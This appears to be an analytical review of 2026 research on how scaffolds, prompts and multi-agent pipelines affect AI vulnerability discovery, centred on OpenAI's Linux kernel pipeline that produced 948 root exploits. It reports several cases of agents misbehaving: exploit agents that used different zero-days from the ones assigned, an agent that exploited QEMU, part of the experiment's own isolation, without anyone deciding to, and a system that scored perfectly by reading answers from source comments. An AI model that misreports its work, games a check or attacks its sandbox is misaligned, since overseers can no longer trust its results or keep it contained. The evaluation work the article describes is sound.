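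### The gain from a better prompt and a map

In the second experiment, the researchers kept each model in its own agent program and changed the input it received from DeepSec. They tested the small Gemma-4-31B, the mid-range GLM-5.1, Composer-2.5, and GPT-5.5, which they considered the strongest.

The minimal prompt only asked for vulnerabilities. The better prompt added a table of vulnerability types, definitions of severity and advice on avoiding false alarms. In the main comparison, the researchers also gave the models a map, built with the static analyser CodeQL, of which functions call each other, where outside data enters the program, and which risky operations that data might reach.

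To compare the results, Galea Curmi and Wilde calculated a severity-weighted yield. A critical flaw counts for 5 points, a high-severity flaw 4, a medium one 3 and a low one 2. Suppose a model finds one high-severity flaw and two medium ones with the minimal prompt, for a score of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. With more help, it finds one critical, one high and one medium flaw, for 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. It still finds three flaws, but its yield is 20% higher.

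The weights are close together, so two medium flaws count for more than one critical flaw. A team worried about a single catastrophic flaw might prefer a different scale.

| Model | Yield with minimal prompt | Yield with better prompt and map | Points gained | Percentage gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54 | 100.5 | 46.5 | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 160.5 | 42.5 | 36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309 | 50.5 | 20% |
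| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | 6 | 2% |

The study's best-known result is that percentage gains fall steadily from the weakest model to the strongest. But the first three models gained roughly the same number of points, with Composer gaining the most, and only GPT-5.5 gained clearly fewer. The first three models' percentages differ mainly because they started from different scores.

It is also unclear that GPT-5.5 was the strongest model for this task. With the better prompt and no map, Composer found more flaws.

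### Separating the prompt from the map

The main comparison changes the prompt and adds the map at the same time. Galea Curmi and Wilde also had results for the better prompt alone, so the two effects can be separated. The next table gives the unweighted average number of security flaws per run.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Better prompt | Better prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
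| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The better prompt helped all four models, and it helped GLM far more than the weaker Gemma. Adding a map of the code then helped only Gemma, while GLM found 41% fewer flaws. The claim that the map helps weaker models is therefore based on one model.

Even GLM's large drop may have another cause. The results for the better prompt came from the first experiment, where GLM's runs cost about $71 each, compared with $24 when it had the map. Composer's costs show a similar gap. The models may have done more work in the earlier runs, though the researchers also calculated costs differently for different models.

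With only two runs per condition, chance strongly affects the results. GLM found 29 flaws with the map in its first run and 55 in its second, compared with 36 and 25 with the minimal prompt, so its average gain came entirely from the second run. GPT-5.5 also did worse with the map in one run and better in the other. Only Gemma and Composer did better with the map in both runs.

Galea Curmi and Wilde tried a second map, made with a tool called Trailmark. With this map and the better prompt, GPT-5.5 found 14% more flaws than with the minimal prompt, while Composer found only 1% more. The gain no longer shrinks steadily from weaker to stronger models. The researchers had chosen the CodeQL map as their main test in advance, so they did not select it for its results. But the 2% figure for GPT-5.5 applies only to that map.

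In another version, the models got a small part of the map and a tool for looking up the rest. The results suggest that a weak model may not use a tool even when it has the most to gain from it. GPT-5.5 used the tool on every batch of files where it was available. Gemma used it on only three of 32 batches in each run, and often incorrectly.

All of these results come from one codebase, so the researchers also tested the same four models on 21 known flaws from CyberGym, giving them the right file but no description of the flaw. Every model found one or two more flaws with the prompt and CodeQL map than without them. Gemma and GPT-5.5 each found one more, so this small test supports the claim that the prompt and map help models in general, but not that they help weaker models more.

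### More agents on the same target

A designer can also change the scaffold by adding agents. David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, compared five agent arrangements with the same tools, basic prompts and per-run budget. They planted one flaw in each of 20 small programs (ten Python web services and ten C network services). They tested three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2) on every program in every arrangement, once with the source code and once without, for a total of 600 runs.

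In the first arrangement, a single agent listed hypotheses and tested them in order until one succeeded. In the second, three agents did this independently and the system kept the best result. In the third, three agents voted on which hypothesis to test, with the runner-up as a fallback. The fourth had a central planner that passed only its top hypothesis to a specialist. The fifth was a hybrid with two branches, each of which tested one hypothesis.

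| Arrangement | Flaws proved, all runs | With source | Without source | Cost per proved flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | 75.0% | 53.3% | $0.143 |
| Hybrid | 51.7% | 71.7% | 31.7% | $0.155 |
| Single agent | 50.8% | 68.3% | 33.3% | $0.058 |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 66.7% | 25.0% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | 36.7% | 53.3% | 20.0% | $0.115 |

More coordination did not reliably help. The central planner did worse than a single agent and cost twice as much per proved flaw. But the planner tested only one suspected flaw, while the single agent could work through a list. This may explain part of the difference, and the planner might have done better if it could have returned to its second suspected flaw.

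A single agent succeeded 50.8% of the time, and at least one of three independent agents succeeded 64.2% of the time. If the agents' chances of success were statistically independent, the second figure would be about 88%. It was lower presumably because all three agents failed on the same difficult programs.

Access to the source code mattered more than the arrangement. The systems proved 67.0% of the flaws with the code and 32.7% without it. These programs had at most 44 lines, so the agents could read everything at once. In a large project, an agent with source access would also have to decide what to read.

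Some flaws went unproved under every arrangement of agents. Adding agents does not provide a skill that all of them lack. One of the C programs contained a simple buffer overflow, and all 15 runs with source code identified the type of flaw, but none proved it. In three other C programs, some runs diagnosed the flaw correctly, but again none proved it.

The three models had similar success rates, from 47.5% to 52.0%, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether scaffolds help weaker models more than stronger ones. It does show that the choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice of model when the models perform similarly.

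### A scaffold that does the finding itself

The most extreme result comes from *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents built on a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines, and the full system found all nine. With the handmade parts switched off, the model produced no crash that proved a flaw, though it pointed to two of the nine faulty lines.

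The scaffold's handmade parts found vulnerabilities themselves. They included patterns for recognising risky code and a collection of inputs, prepared by the researchers, that the system ran under AddressSanitizer. These conventional parts accounted for seven of the nine discoveries, and the only flaw credited to the model's own reading was also found by another part of the system. The results therefore don't show that the scaffold turned a weak model into a good one.

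This differs from giving a model a better prompt, which can bring out an ability the model already has. A fuzzer with good starting inputs can find a flaw without any model. Riegler and colleagues similarly warn evaluators not to credit a model with its scaffold's work, and they use the result to argue that regulators should assess whole systems.

The researchers had also refined their system over five versions on these same nine flaws, so the perfect score does not predict how well it would do on other software. An early version scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the source code, a mistake the researchers caught and fixed.

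The gap between nine and zero is still informative about this system, since the model and the program stayed the same. But Riegler and colleagues tested only one model size, so the gap cannot show that small models benefit more from the handmade parts than large ones do. A large model might have found most of the flaws without those parts.

### SWE-Test's comparison of agent programs

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, measured a narrower skill. They ran a fuzzer on real C and C++ programs and recorded branches where an input had taken the less common path. An agent then had to write its own input that reached the same path. The fuzzer had already reached each path, so the researchers knew that a solution existed, and the agent could not have memorised it from a bug report.

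The benchmark has 60 of these tasks, and agents attempted each one in two conditions. In the first, they had to work out the input without running a check, while in the second, a program reported how close each input had come. Reaching a path is only part of finding a vulnerability, but it resembles the step at which many CyberGym runs fail.

The table shows the share of tasks solved. "Own agent" means the coding agent made by the model's developer, and Terminus 2 is an agent program that Shi and colleagues treat as neutral.

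| Model | Terminus 2, feedback | Own agent, feedback | Claude Code, feedback | Claude Code, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | not tested | not tested | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | not tested | 41.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | not tested | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | not tested | not tested | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
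| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | not tested | 23.3% | 1.7% |

The agent program made a large difference. Qwen3.7-Max solved none of the tasks in Terminus 2 and 30% of them in Claude Code. Shi and colleagues emphasise that two models did better in their own companies' agents than in Terminus 2. Both did better still in Claude Code, which a competitor built, so a model does not necessarily work best in the agent its developer designed for it.

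Kimi-K2.6 solved far fewer tasks in Terminus 2 than in Kimi's own agent, even though it made more tool calls, with a median of 242.5 per task compared with 68. The researchers conclude that the agent program affects how well a model turns its actions into progress, but they did not isolate the feature responsible.

Feedback helped every model in Claude Code, raising the average from 19.3% to 36.4%. The agents reached the right function more often, and when they did, they more often satisfied the condition that guarded the path. This supports Glazunov and Brand's view that a model should be able to test an idea and correct it.

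Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so small differences may be due to chance. The amount of reasoning also matters. With feedback, GLM-5.1 solved 25.0% of the tasks at its low reasoning setting and 38.3% at its high one, a difference as large as some of the gains from feedback.

### Whether weaker models gain more

The claim that scaffolds help weaker models more is a claim about an interaction, because it says the scaffold's effect depends on the model. To test it, researchers need to run at least two models with each of two scaffolds. They calculate how much each model gains from the better scaffold, then subtract the strong model's gain from the weak model's. If the difference is clearly positive, the claim holds for the models and scaffolds tested.

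The claim that weaker models gain more from a change of scaffold can depend on which scaffold is used to rank them. In SWE-Test, moving from Terminus 2 to Claude Code raised GLM-5.2's score by 31.7 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 14.3. GLM-5.2 scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Terminus 2 but higher in Claude Code, so the result supports the claim only if the models are ranked by their Terminus 2 scores.

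Researchers usually rank models by their scores in the plainer scaffold, which favours the claim that weaker models gain more from a better scaffold. A model that scores low there by chance, or because the plain scaffold happens to handicap it, will look weak and then appear to gain a lot. Using an independent measure of strength avoids this problem.

SWE-Test's results on feedback are better evidence. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.2, the two best models with feedback, gained 5 and 15 points from it, while the other five gained an average of 20. The pattern is similar if we rank the models by their scores without feedback. The best model still failed almost half of the tasks, so it had room to improve.

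*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models on CyberGym and found that which model benefited more depended on the part of the scaffold. Guidance from static analysis raised the older model's successes by 132.9% and the newer one's by 57.7%. But removing a part that analysed the running program reduced the older model's successes by about 25% and the newer one's by about 42%.

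Written instructions give another mixed result. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, had agents write and revise their own guides to searching for flaws, without changing the models or the agent programs. They then tested the guides on 371 known vulnerabilities that had not appeared in the practice set:

| Model | Found without a guide | Found with a guide | Writer of the guide |
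|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 | 17 | GLM-5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 23 | GPT-5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9 | 24 | GLM-5.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 42 | GLM-5.1 |

The models with low starting scores gained most, including GPT-5.4, which is not generally a weak model. Its low score may reflect its agent program or a tendency to stop early. Wang, Ng and colleagues caution that they did not separate the effects of the models from those of the agent programs.

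The guides also suited different models. GPT-5.4's guide contained instructions to concentrate on a few parts of the program and left many decisions to the agent. GLM-5.1's guide spelled out the steps and repeated the instruction to continue. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found 7 flaws with GPT-5.4's guide and 17 with GLM-5.1's. The researchers produced each guide only once, so another attempt might have led to a different result.

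A scaffold made for one model can make another perform worse. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes a program that automatically improves scaffolds for a particular model. A scaffold built this way for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 percentage points on SEC-bench, a set of software security tasks. The same scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, less than the 32.2-point gain from a scaffold made for Gemma.

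*VulnGym* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in whole projects, also found no single agent program that was best for every model. By one of its measures, DeepSeek-V4-Flash detected 22.6% of the hard cases when run in OpenHands and 9.7% in Claude Code, while GLM-5.2 detected 6.5% in OpenHands and 12.9% in Claude Code. The percentages suggest that there were only about 31 hard cases, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

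### Evidence from outside security

Experiments on ordinary programming give the claim some support. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that elaborate scaffolds generally helped less as models improved. One scaffold's advantage over a minimal one fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. But the weakest models could not always use a complex scaffold.

*Harness-Zero* (2026) gives an example of that limit. In one scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed every step before the agent took it. The two strongest models scored 1 and 4 points higher with this scaffold than with one made of ordinary code, but the weakest scored 12 points lower. As a reviewer, the weakest model replaced about two thirds of the steps it examined, and its changes did more harm than good, so a scaffold that relies on the model's judgement can add to its mistakes.

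The strongest evidence against the claim comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which used general research and reasoning tasks. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less to more capable models. But on the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds. The predicted pattern appeared only on the easiest level, and only in part of the data.

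These results may be consistent if a scaffold helps most on tasks that a model can almost do. A weak model that can use the scaffold would then gain on many easy tasks, while a strong model, which already solves those, would gain on harder ones. On this view, GPT-5.5 gained little from a map of Conduit because it could work out the calls by reading the code. In a program the size of an operating system, a map might save it a great deal of work.

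That explanation remains a guess, since none of these studies varied the difficulty of real vulnerability searches along with the model and the scaffold. A good test would use the same targets, budgets and amount of reasoning for every combination of model and scaffold, with enough repeated runs to measure how much results vary by chance. It would also use a separate test to rank the models.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran a small experiment of this kind with three models and three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. But the researchers deliberately chose models of similar strength, which makes the model's effect look smaller and reversals more likely.

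An experiment on vulnerability discovery would need models ranging from something like Gemma to something like Mythos Preview, and targets ranging from small programs to browsers and kernels. The claim would fail if scaffolding helped the strongest models find as many extra confirmed flaws as it helped the weak ones find, on targets where the strongest models still had flaws left to find.

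## OpenAI's five-stage pipeline for the Linux kernel

In autumn 2026, OpenAI ran part of such an experiment on the Linux kernel, putting two models through the same pipeline. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a system that finds vulnerabilities, exploits them and drafts patches. One run in mid-October produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, and this result is the strongest recent case for building an elaborate system around a strong model.

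OpenAI chose the Linux kernel for its importance and size, according to *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026). The kernel runs Android phones, cloud servers and supercomputers, and has more than 40 million lines of code. All 948 exploits are for local privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine gains root access, which lets them read and change everything on it. An outside attacker would first need another way to get into the machine. Mythos Preview had already written exploits of this kind for Linux, but no remote ones.

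### The five stages

Two groups of agents carry out the first stage, discovery. Scouts look for security-relevant code that a user with few privileges can reach. In the October run, they narrowed the search to about 7% of the kernel. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) puts this portion at 2.8 million lines. Analysts then read this code and write up possible flaws.

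In the validation stage, triage agents try to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated virtual machine and save the evidence. Another group of agents then assesses exploitability by taking the most promising flaws and trying to write exploits that gain root or leak information on machines with desktop Linux's standard defences switched on. In the fourth stage, agents draft patches. Finally, security researchers check every exploit, patch and proposed severity rating before OpenAI reports a flaw to the maintainers.

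Most of the pipeline handles suspected vulnerabilities that the model has already found. OpenAI explains that discovery produced thousands of candidates, too many for its researchers to sort by hand. The harder problem was determining which ones were reproducible, what an attacker could gain from them, and which the maintainers should see first.

In Anthropic's set-up for Mythos Preview, one agent in a container did the searching, testing and exploiting in a single run. OpenAI gives these jobs to separate agents, but both companies start by having a model pick out promising code. The October run would probably count as A4 on Lbath and colleagues' scale of autonomy, because people chose the target and checked the results.

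### From 2,308 suspicions to 948 flaws

The table shows the October run stage by stage. The last column divides the total cost of $1,213,430 by the number of findings left at each stage.

| Result | Number | Share of the previous row | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 2,308 | – | $526 |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 74.7% | $704 |
| Distinct flaws with a root exploit | 948 | 55.0% | $1,280 |

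The agents also wrote proofs of concept for 291 information leaks. If these do not overlap with the 948, about 485 of the reproduced flaws led to neither result. Some of those may be useless to an attacker, and others may have been too difficult for the agents to exploit or may never have reached the exploit stage.

The analysts delivered their 2,308 candidates within 12 hours, and triage agents reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours. The 30 hours cover only reproduction, although the title of The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) gives them as the length of the whole run.

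Practical tests confirmed three out of four suspected flaws, and the analysts' accuracy impressed OpenAI's researchers. When clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on FreeBSD files with a small open-weight model, only one of 30 findings was a real defect. The two searches differed in almost every respect, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress. The share of suspected flaws that were real in OpenAI's run may be above 75%, because an agent can fail to trigger a real flaw.

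The 55% may understate the share of distinct flaws that the exploit agents exploited. The agents wrote 1,169 working root exploits, which OpenAI reduced to 948 by grouping those that traced back to the same flaw. If the 1,724 reproduced findings also contained duplicates, the true share is higher.

These percentages don't measure how many flaws the search missed. The agents confirmed about one flaw for every 1,600 lines they audited, but nobody knows how many more that code contains. The scouts also excluded 93% of the kernel, so the search would have missed any flaw there that an ordinary user can in fact reach.

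The results also depended on OpenAI's target, a stock desktop system that exposes a lot of kernel code to its users. OpenNET reports that only 21 of the root exploits and 25 of the leaks worked in the hardened environment of kernelCTF, Google's contest for kernel exploits. That environment closes off many parts of the kernel, and an exploit written for one system may need changes before it works on another. Still, 21 is a large number for kernelCTF, where contestants had demonstrated 26 root exploits in all of 2026.

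### When an exploit uses the wrong flaw

A program can easily check whether an ordinary user has become root, but this check does not show how the agent gained root. In an early run, the exploit agents reported 200 successes, and human reviewers found that in 20 of them the agent had used a different zero-day from the one assigned.

If an exploit uses a different flaw from the one reported, patching the reported flaw does not stop it. The same problem had arisen in ExploitGym. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the reported flaw.

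OpenNET describes a case in which an agent was testing a kernel flaw, but its attempts kept ending in a crash. The agent traced the crashes to a bug in QEMU, the program that emulated the test machine, and included that bug in its report. An agent at the next stage then wrote an exploit for QEMU. QEMU was part of the isolation around the experiment, but because the stages ran in a fixed order, the pipeline passed the bug on as if it were another flaw in the target, without anyone having decided to pursue it.

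### What the $1.2 million covers

OpenAI's figure of $1,279 per exploit is the total cost of $1,213,430 divided by 948 exploits, rounded down from $1,279.99. The $704 per reproduced flaw is based on the same total, so it includes the later work on exploits and patches. Finding and reproducing a flaw must have cost less than $704 on average.

These averages are based on 948 successes, so luck affects them much less than it affects Anthropic's OpenBSD estimate, which rested on a single critical flaw. But they apply only to this kernel, this kind of flaw and this model. The next run on the same code would presumably cost more per flaw once maintainers have fixed the ones the agents found most easily.

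The bill covers only API credits, the price of using the model. It leaves out the salaries of the people who built the pipeline and the earlier runs in which OpenAI developed it, including the one with the 20 misattributed exploits. It also leaves out human review, which could easily be a large expense. If one researcher needed a full working day to check each exploit, its patch and its severity rating, 948 exploits would take about four years.

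OpenNET compares the $1,279 with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the hacking contests Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN pay for a similar exploit, 16 to 55 times as much. This comparison overstates the pipeline's cost advantage, because prize money also rewards skill and giving up a valuable secret, and has to cover the contestant's labour, while OpenAI's figure includes no labour. Even if staff costs doubled or tripled the bill, each exploit would still have cost less than the smallest of these prizes.

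### How much the pipeline contributed

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier security model, had found 24 local privilege escalation exploits for Linux. The October run produced 948, about 40 times as many, but both the model and the way of working had changed, so the increase cannot be credited to the pipeline alone. In that summer's programme, Patch the Planet, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits set objectives and refined the prompts while GPT-5.5-Cyber built a fuzzing lab covering dozens of entry points, according to OpenAI. The lab took less than a day to build, and the engineers estimated that building it by hand would have taken them at least several weeks.

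A better-controlled comparison keeps the scaffold the same and changes the model. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, exploited 166 Linux flaws in the same research harness. The newer model exploited 948, or 5.7 times as many, and OpenAI concludes that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. OpenAI had not yet released the newer model when it published the Linux results, but introduced it a day later as GPT-6 Cyber. (OpenNET instead names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber, which conflicts with OpenAI's account.)

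Part of that difference may come from specialisation, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber for security work and GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored only 1.5 times as high as its specialised predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, which reached 32.1%. A general model may also refuse to write exploits. In another OpenAI test, built from flaws in GitLab, PostgreSQL and Jenkins, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks while the general GPT-6 Astra refused all of them, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). If GPT-5.6 Sol refused some of the Linux work, the figure of 166 understates what it could do.

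There seems to be no comparison that keeps the model fixed and removes the scaffold. Markovic, The Hacker News and OpenNET describe no run in which the same model searched the same 2.8 million lines with only a shell and a similar budget. The model and scaffold found the 948 flaws together, so without such a run, nobody can say what share a plain agent would have found.

The nearest substitute is an earlier search of the kernel by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who used Claude Code with almost no scaffold. InfoQ (2026) reported in April that he had five confirmed vulnerabilities and hundreds of crashes that a person still needed to validate. His five are not comparable with OpenAI's 948, because he used an older model and there is no sign that he spent anything like $1.2 million. But his backlog suggests that a pipeline helps with validation, since his agent produced more crashes than he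 could check, and OpenAI gave most of its checking to other agents.

The scouts' contribution is easier to estimate. If the cost of reading grows in proportion to the amount of code, the analysts' work would have cost about 14 times as much for the whole kernel. But Anthropic's much simpler file ranking offers a similar saving. Agents built on OpenAI's model do all the work up to the human review, so a single agent might carry out the same steps if given enough time and instructed to do so. The number of confirmed, sorted results can fairly be credited to the pipeline, but it is unknown whether the pipeline found flaws that many plain agents would have missed.

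The exploits provide some evidence of the model's own ability. OpenAI counted at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to both its researchers and outside specialists in kernel exploitation. If no human expert knew these techniques, the pipeline's designers could not have put them in the instructions. OpenAI has withheld the technical details for safety reasons.

### The Firefox flaws

OpenAI also used GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only to selected customers, to search Firefox. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown high-severity vulnerabilities. Mozilla assigned that rating, so the number does not depend on the model's judgement, which had proved too pessimistic in Anthropic's reviews. The model also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

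GPT-6 Cyber found almost six times as many high-severity flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had earlier in the year, even though Mozilla had since removed hundreds of flaws with the help of Mythos Preview. However, Firefox's code had also changed between the two searches, and it is unclear how large OpenAI's search was or whether it used the Linux pipeline or something simpler. The result is therefore better evidence about the model than about the scaffold.

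OpenAI sent Mozilla evidence, reproducible tests and proposed fixes, and Mozilla began releasing corrections soon afterwards. Developers can run the tests before and after a change to check whether it fixed the flaw.

### Flaws already under discussion, and the maintainers' response

According to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026), about a third of the Linux flaws were already under public discussion. If that share applies to the 948, roughly 630 were new to the public. The overlap lowers the number of new discoveries, but it is also a sign that the flaws are real, since other people had noticed them too.

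Many groups now search the kernel with similar tools, which conflicts with the assumption behind coordinated disclosure that two finders will rarely find the same bug. TechSpot reported that AI code review and language models had caught most of the bugs in recent kernel releases.

News reports that nearly 1,000 flaws had been "patched" or "fixed" were premature. Leong (2026) opens *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* with such a claim but later explains that the agents drafted candidate patches for people to review. According to InternetUA, OpenAI had sent the kernel's developers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes by the time it launched GPT-6 Cyber. If all 304 are among the 948, about two thirds of the 948 had not yet reached the developers some three weeks after the run.

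OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly to patch the vulnerabilities. A proposed fix saves them some work, but they still have to judge it. *Learning From Developers* (Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of patch reviews for the kernel's memory-management subsystem and found that reviewing still depends primarily on people, despite a wide range of automatic checking tools.

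*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* gives good reasons not to hurry this step. In it, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour, and few patches passed. Some patches blocked only part of the vulnerable code, and others satisfied the tests without removing the cause. They think a highly automated pipeline is currently more likely to disrupt a program, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the original.

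That conclusion may be too harsh on OpenAI's system. The six flaws were unusually complex, the models were older, and OpenAI's researchers check each patch before sending it. But testing a patch against a single exploit could still mislead them in the same way.

Maintainers can also delete code instead of repairing it. TechSpot reported that maintainers had removed a batch of old drivers earlier in 2026, along with all kernel support for ISDN, an obsolete way of sending data over telephone lines. Most kernel vulnerabilities recorded by then were low priority or affected similar old drivers and features. OpenAI's 948 flaws are harder to remove this way because each gives an ordinary user root access on a current desktop system, and much of the code involved is probably still in use.

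## More reports, slow patches and criminal use

OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits came late in a record year for vulnerability reports. The US government's vulnerability database had logged 45,207 new flaws by 27 July, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026).

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gained 5,045 entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that the number Google rated as high-risk rose faster, from 131 to 350, but still made up only 3% of August's total. Google reserves that rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and widely without overcoming major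 defences.

### How much of the rise comes from AI

The number of reported vulnerabilities was growing long before language models could find flaws on their own. Submissions to the US vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). A few companies, including Oracle and the router maker Totolink, account for many of this year's entries.

Some open-source projects also assign CVE numbers automatically, which inflates the total. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*, gives the example of the Linux kernel, which appeared in about 5,000 entries between January and August. That averages about 625 a month, too few to explain an increase of nearly 5,700. Google did not see attackers exploit any of these kernel vulnerabilities as zero-days.

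The timing suggests that AI explains part of the rest. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of these organisations may also have assigned more people to look for vulnerabilities.

Nobody has a reliable figure for AI's share of CVE entries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 entries to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total by early November. Other companies' models add to that number. CVE records have no standard field for AI, so Google could only label some flaws as "likely" AI-discovered. Neither Greig nor Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, explains how Google chose those flaws.

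Google acknowledges that its count is too low. Markovic (2026) explains in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. AI probably also found some of the flaws that Google did not attribute to it.

With that caveat, the two groups look different. Half of the likely AI-found flaws let an attacker run code remotely on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the likely AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69% of the others. The shares rated high-risk were similar, at 4% and 3% respectively.

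Google thinks much of this pattern comes from which software researchers choose for their agents to search. Someone who pays for a search will usually choose important software, where flaws tend to matter more. The figures therefore don't show that models are better than people at recognising serious flaws.

AI also raises the number of reported vulnerabilities by adding more software in which people can find flaws. Mascellino reports more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related software in 2026. Of these, 782 were in frameworks for coordinating agents, which developers use to build scaffolds.

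### What curl's maintainers received

In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg of curl published a blog post called "Death by a thousand slops", about worthless AI-written reports that take almost no effort to send but take maintainers time to disprove. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites the post as an example of the reports maintainers used to receive from language models, and describes the ones they get now as high-quality.

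Curl's experience partly supports this. The many bug fixes that Stenberg credits to AISLE and other AI tools began within a few months of that post. But better models were only part of the reason, because AISLE's staff also checked its findings, whereas people who send slop typically pass on whatever a chatbot tells them.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner service, introduced in October, has returned some of the checking to maintainers. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the service's first 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities. A rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug, so these reports are more useful than slop, but they can take longer to judge because a plausible report needs careful reading.

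Anthropic works this way because its models produce candidate vulnerabilities far faster than people can review them. The service is free and maintainers must sign up for it, so those who receive its reports have at least agreed to the extra work.

### Where the patches get stuck

A valid report protects users only after someone writes a patch and the users install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. The latest count, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), is 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 vulnerabilities, or about 12%.

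Other published figures are far lower or slightly higher, mainly because they compare the patches with different totals:

| Date in 2026 | Compared with | Total | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Early September | All candidates | about 26,000 | 202 | 0.8% |
| 2 November | All candidates | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
| 30 November | All flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

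The May figures come from eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, and the September and early November figures come from VulnCheck. VulnCheck cites the low percentages as evidence that Anthropic is overwhelming maintainers. But most of the candidates were still waiting for human review at Anthropic, and maintainers can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 12% is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping.

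The two November counts of patches also disagree, and the reason is unclear. VulnCheck relied on Anthropic's public ledger, which may be slow to mark flaws as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) adds that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

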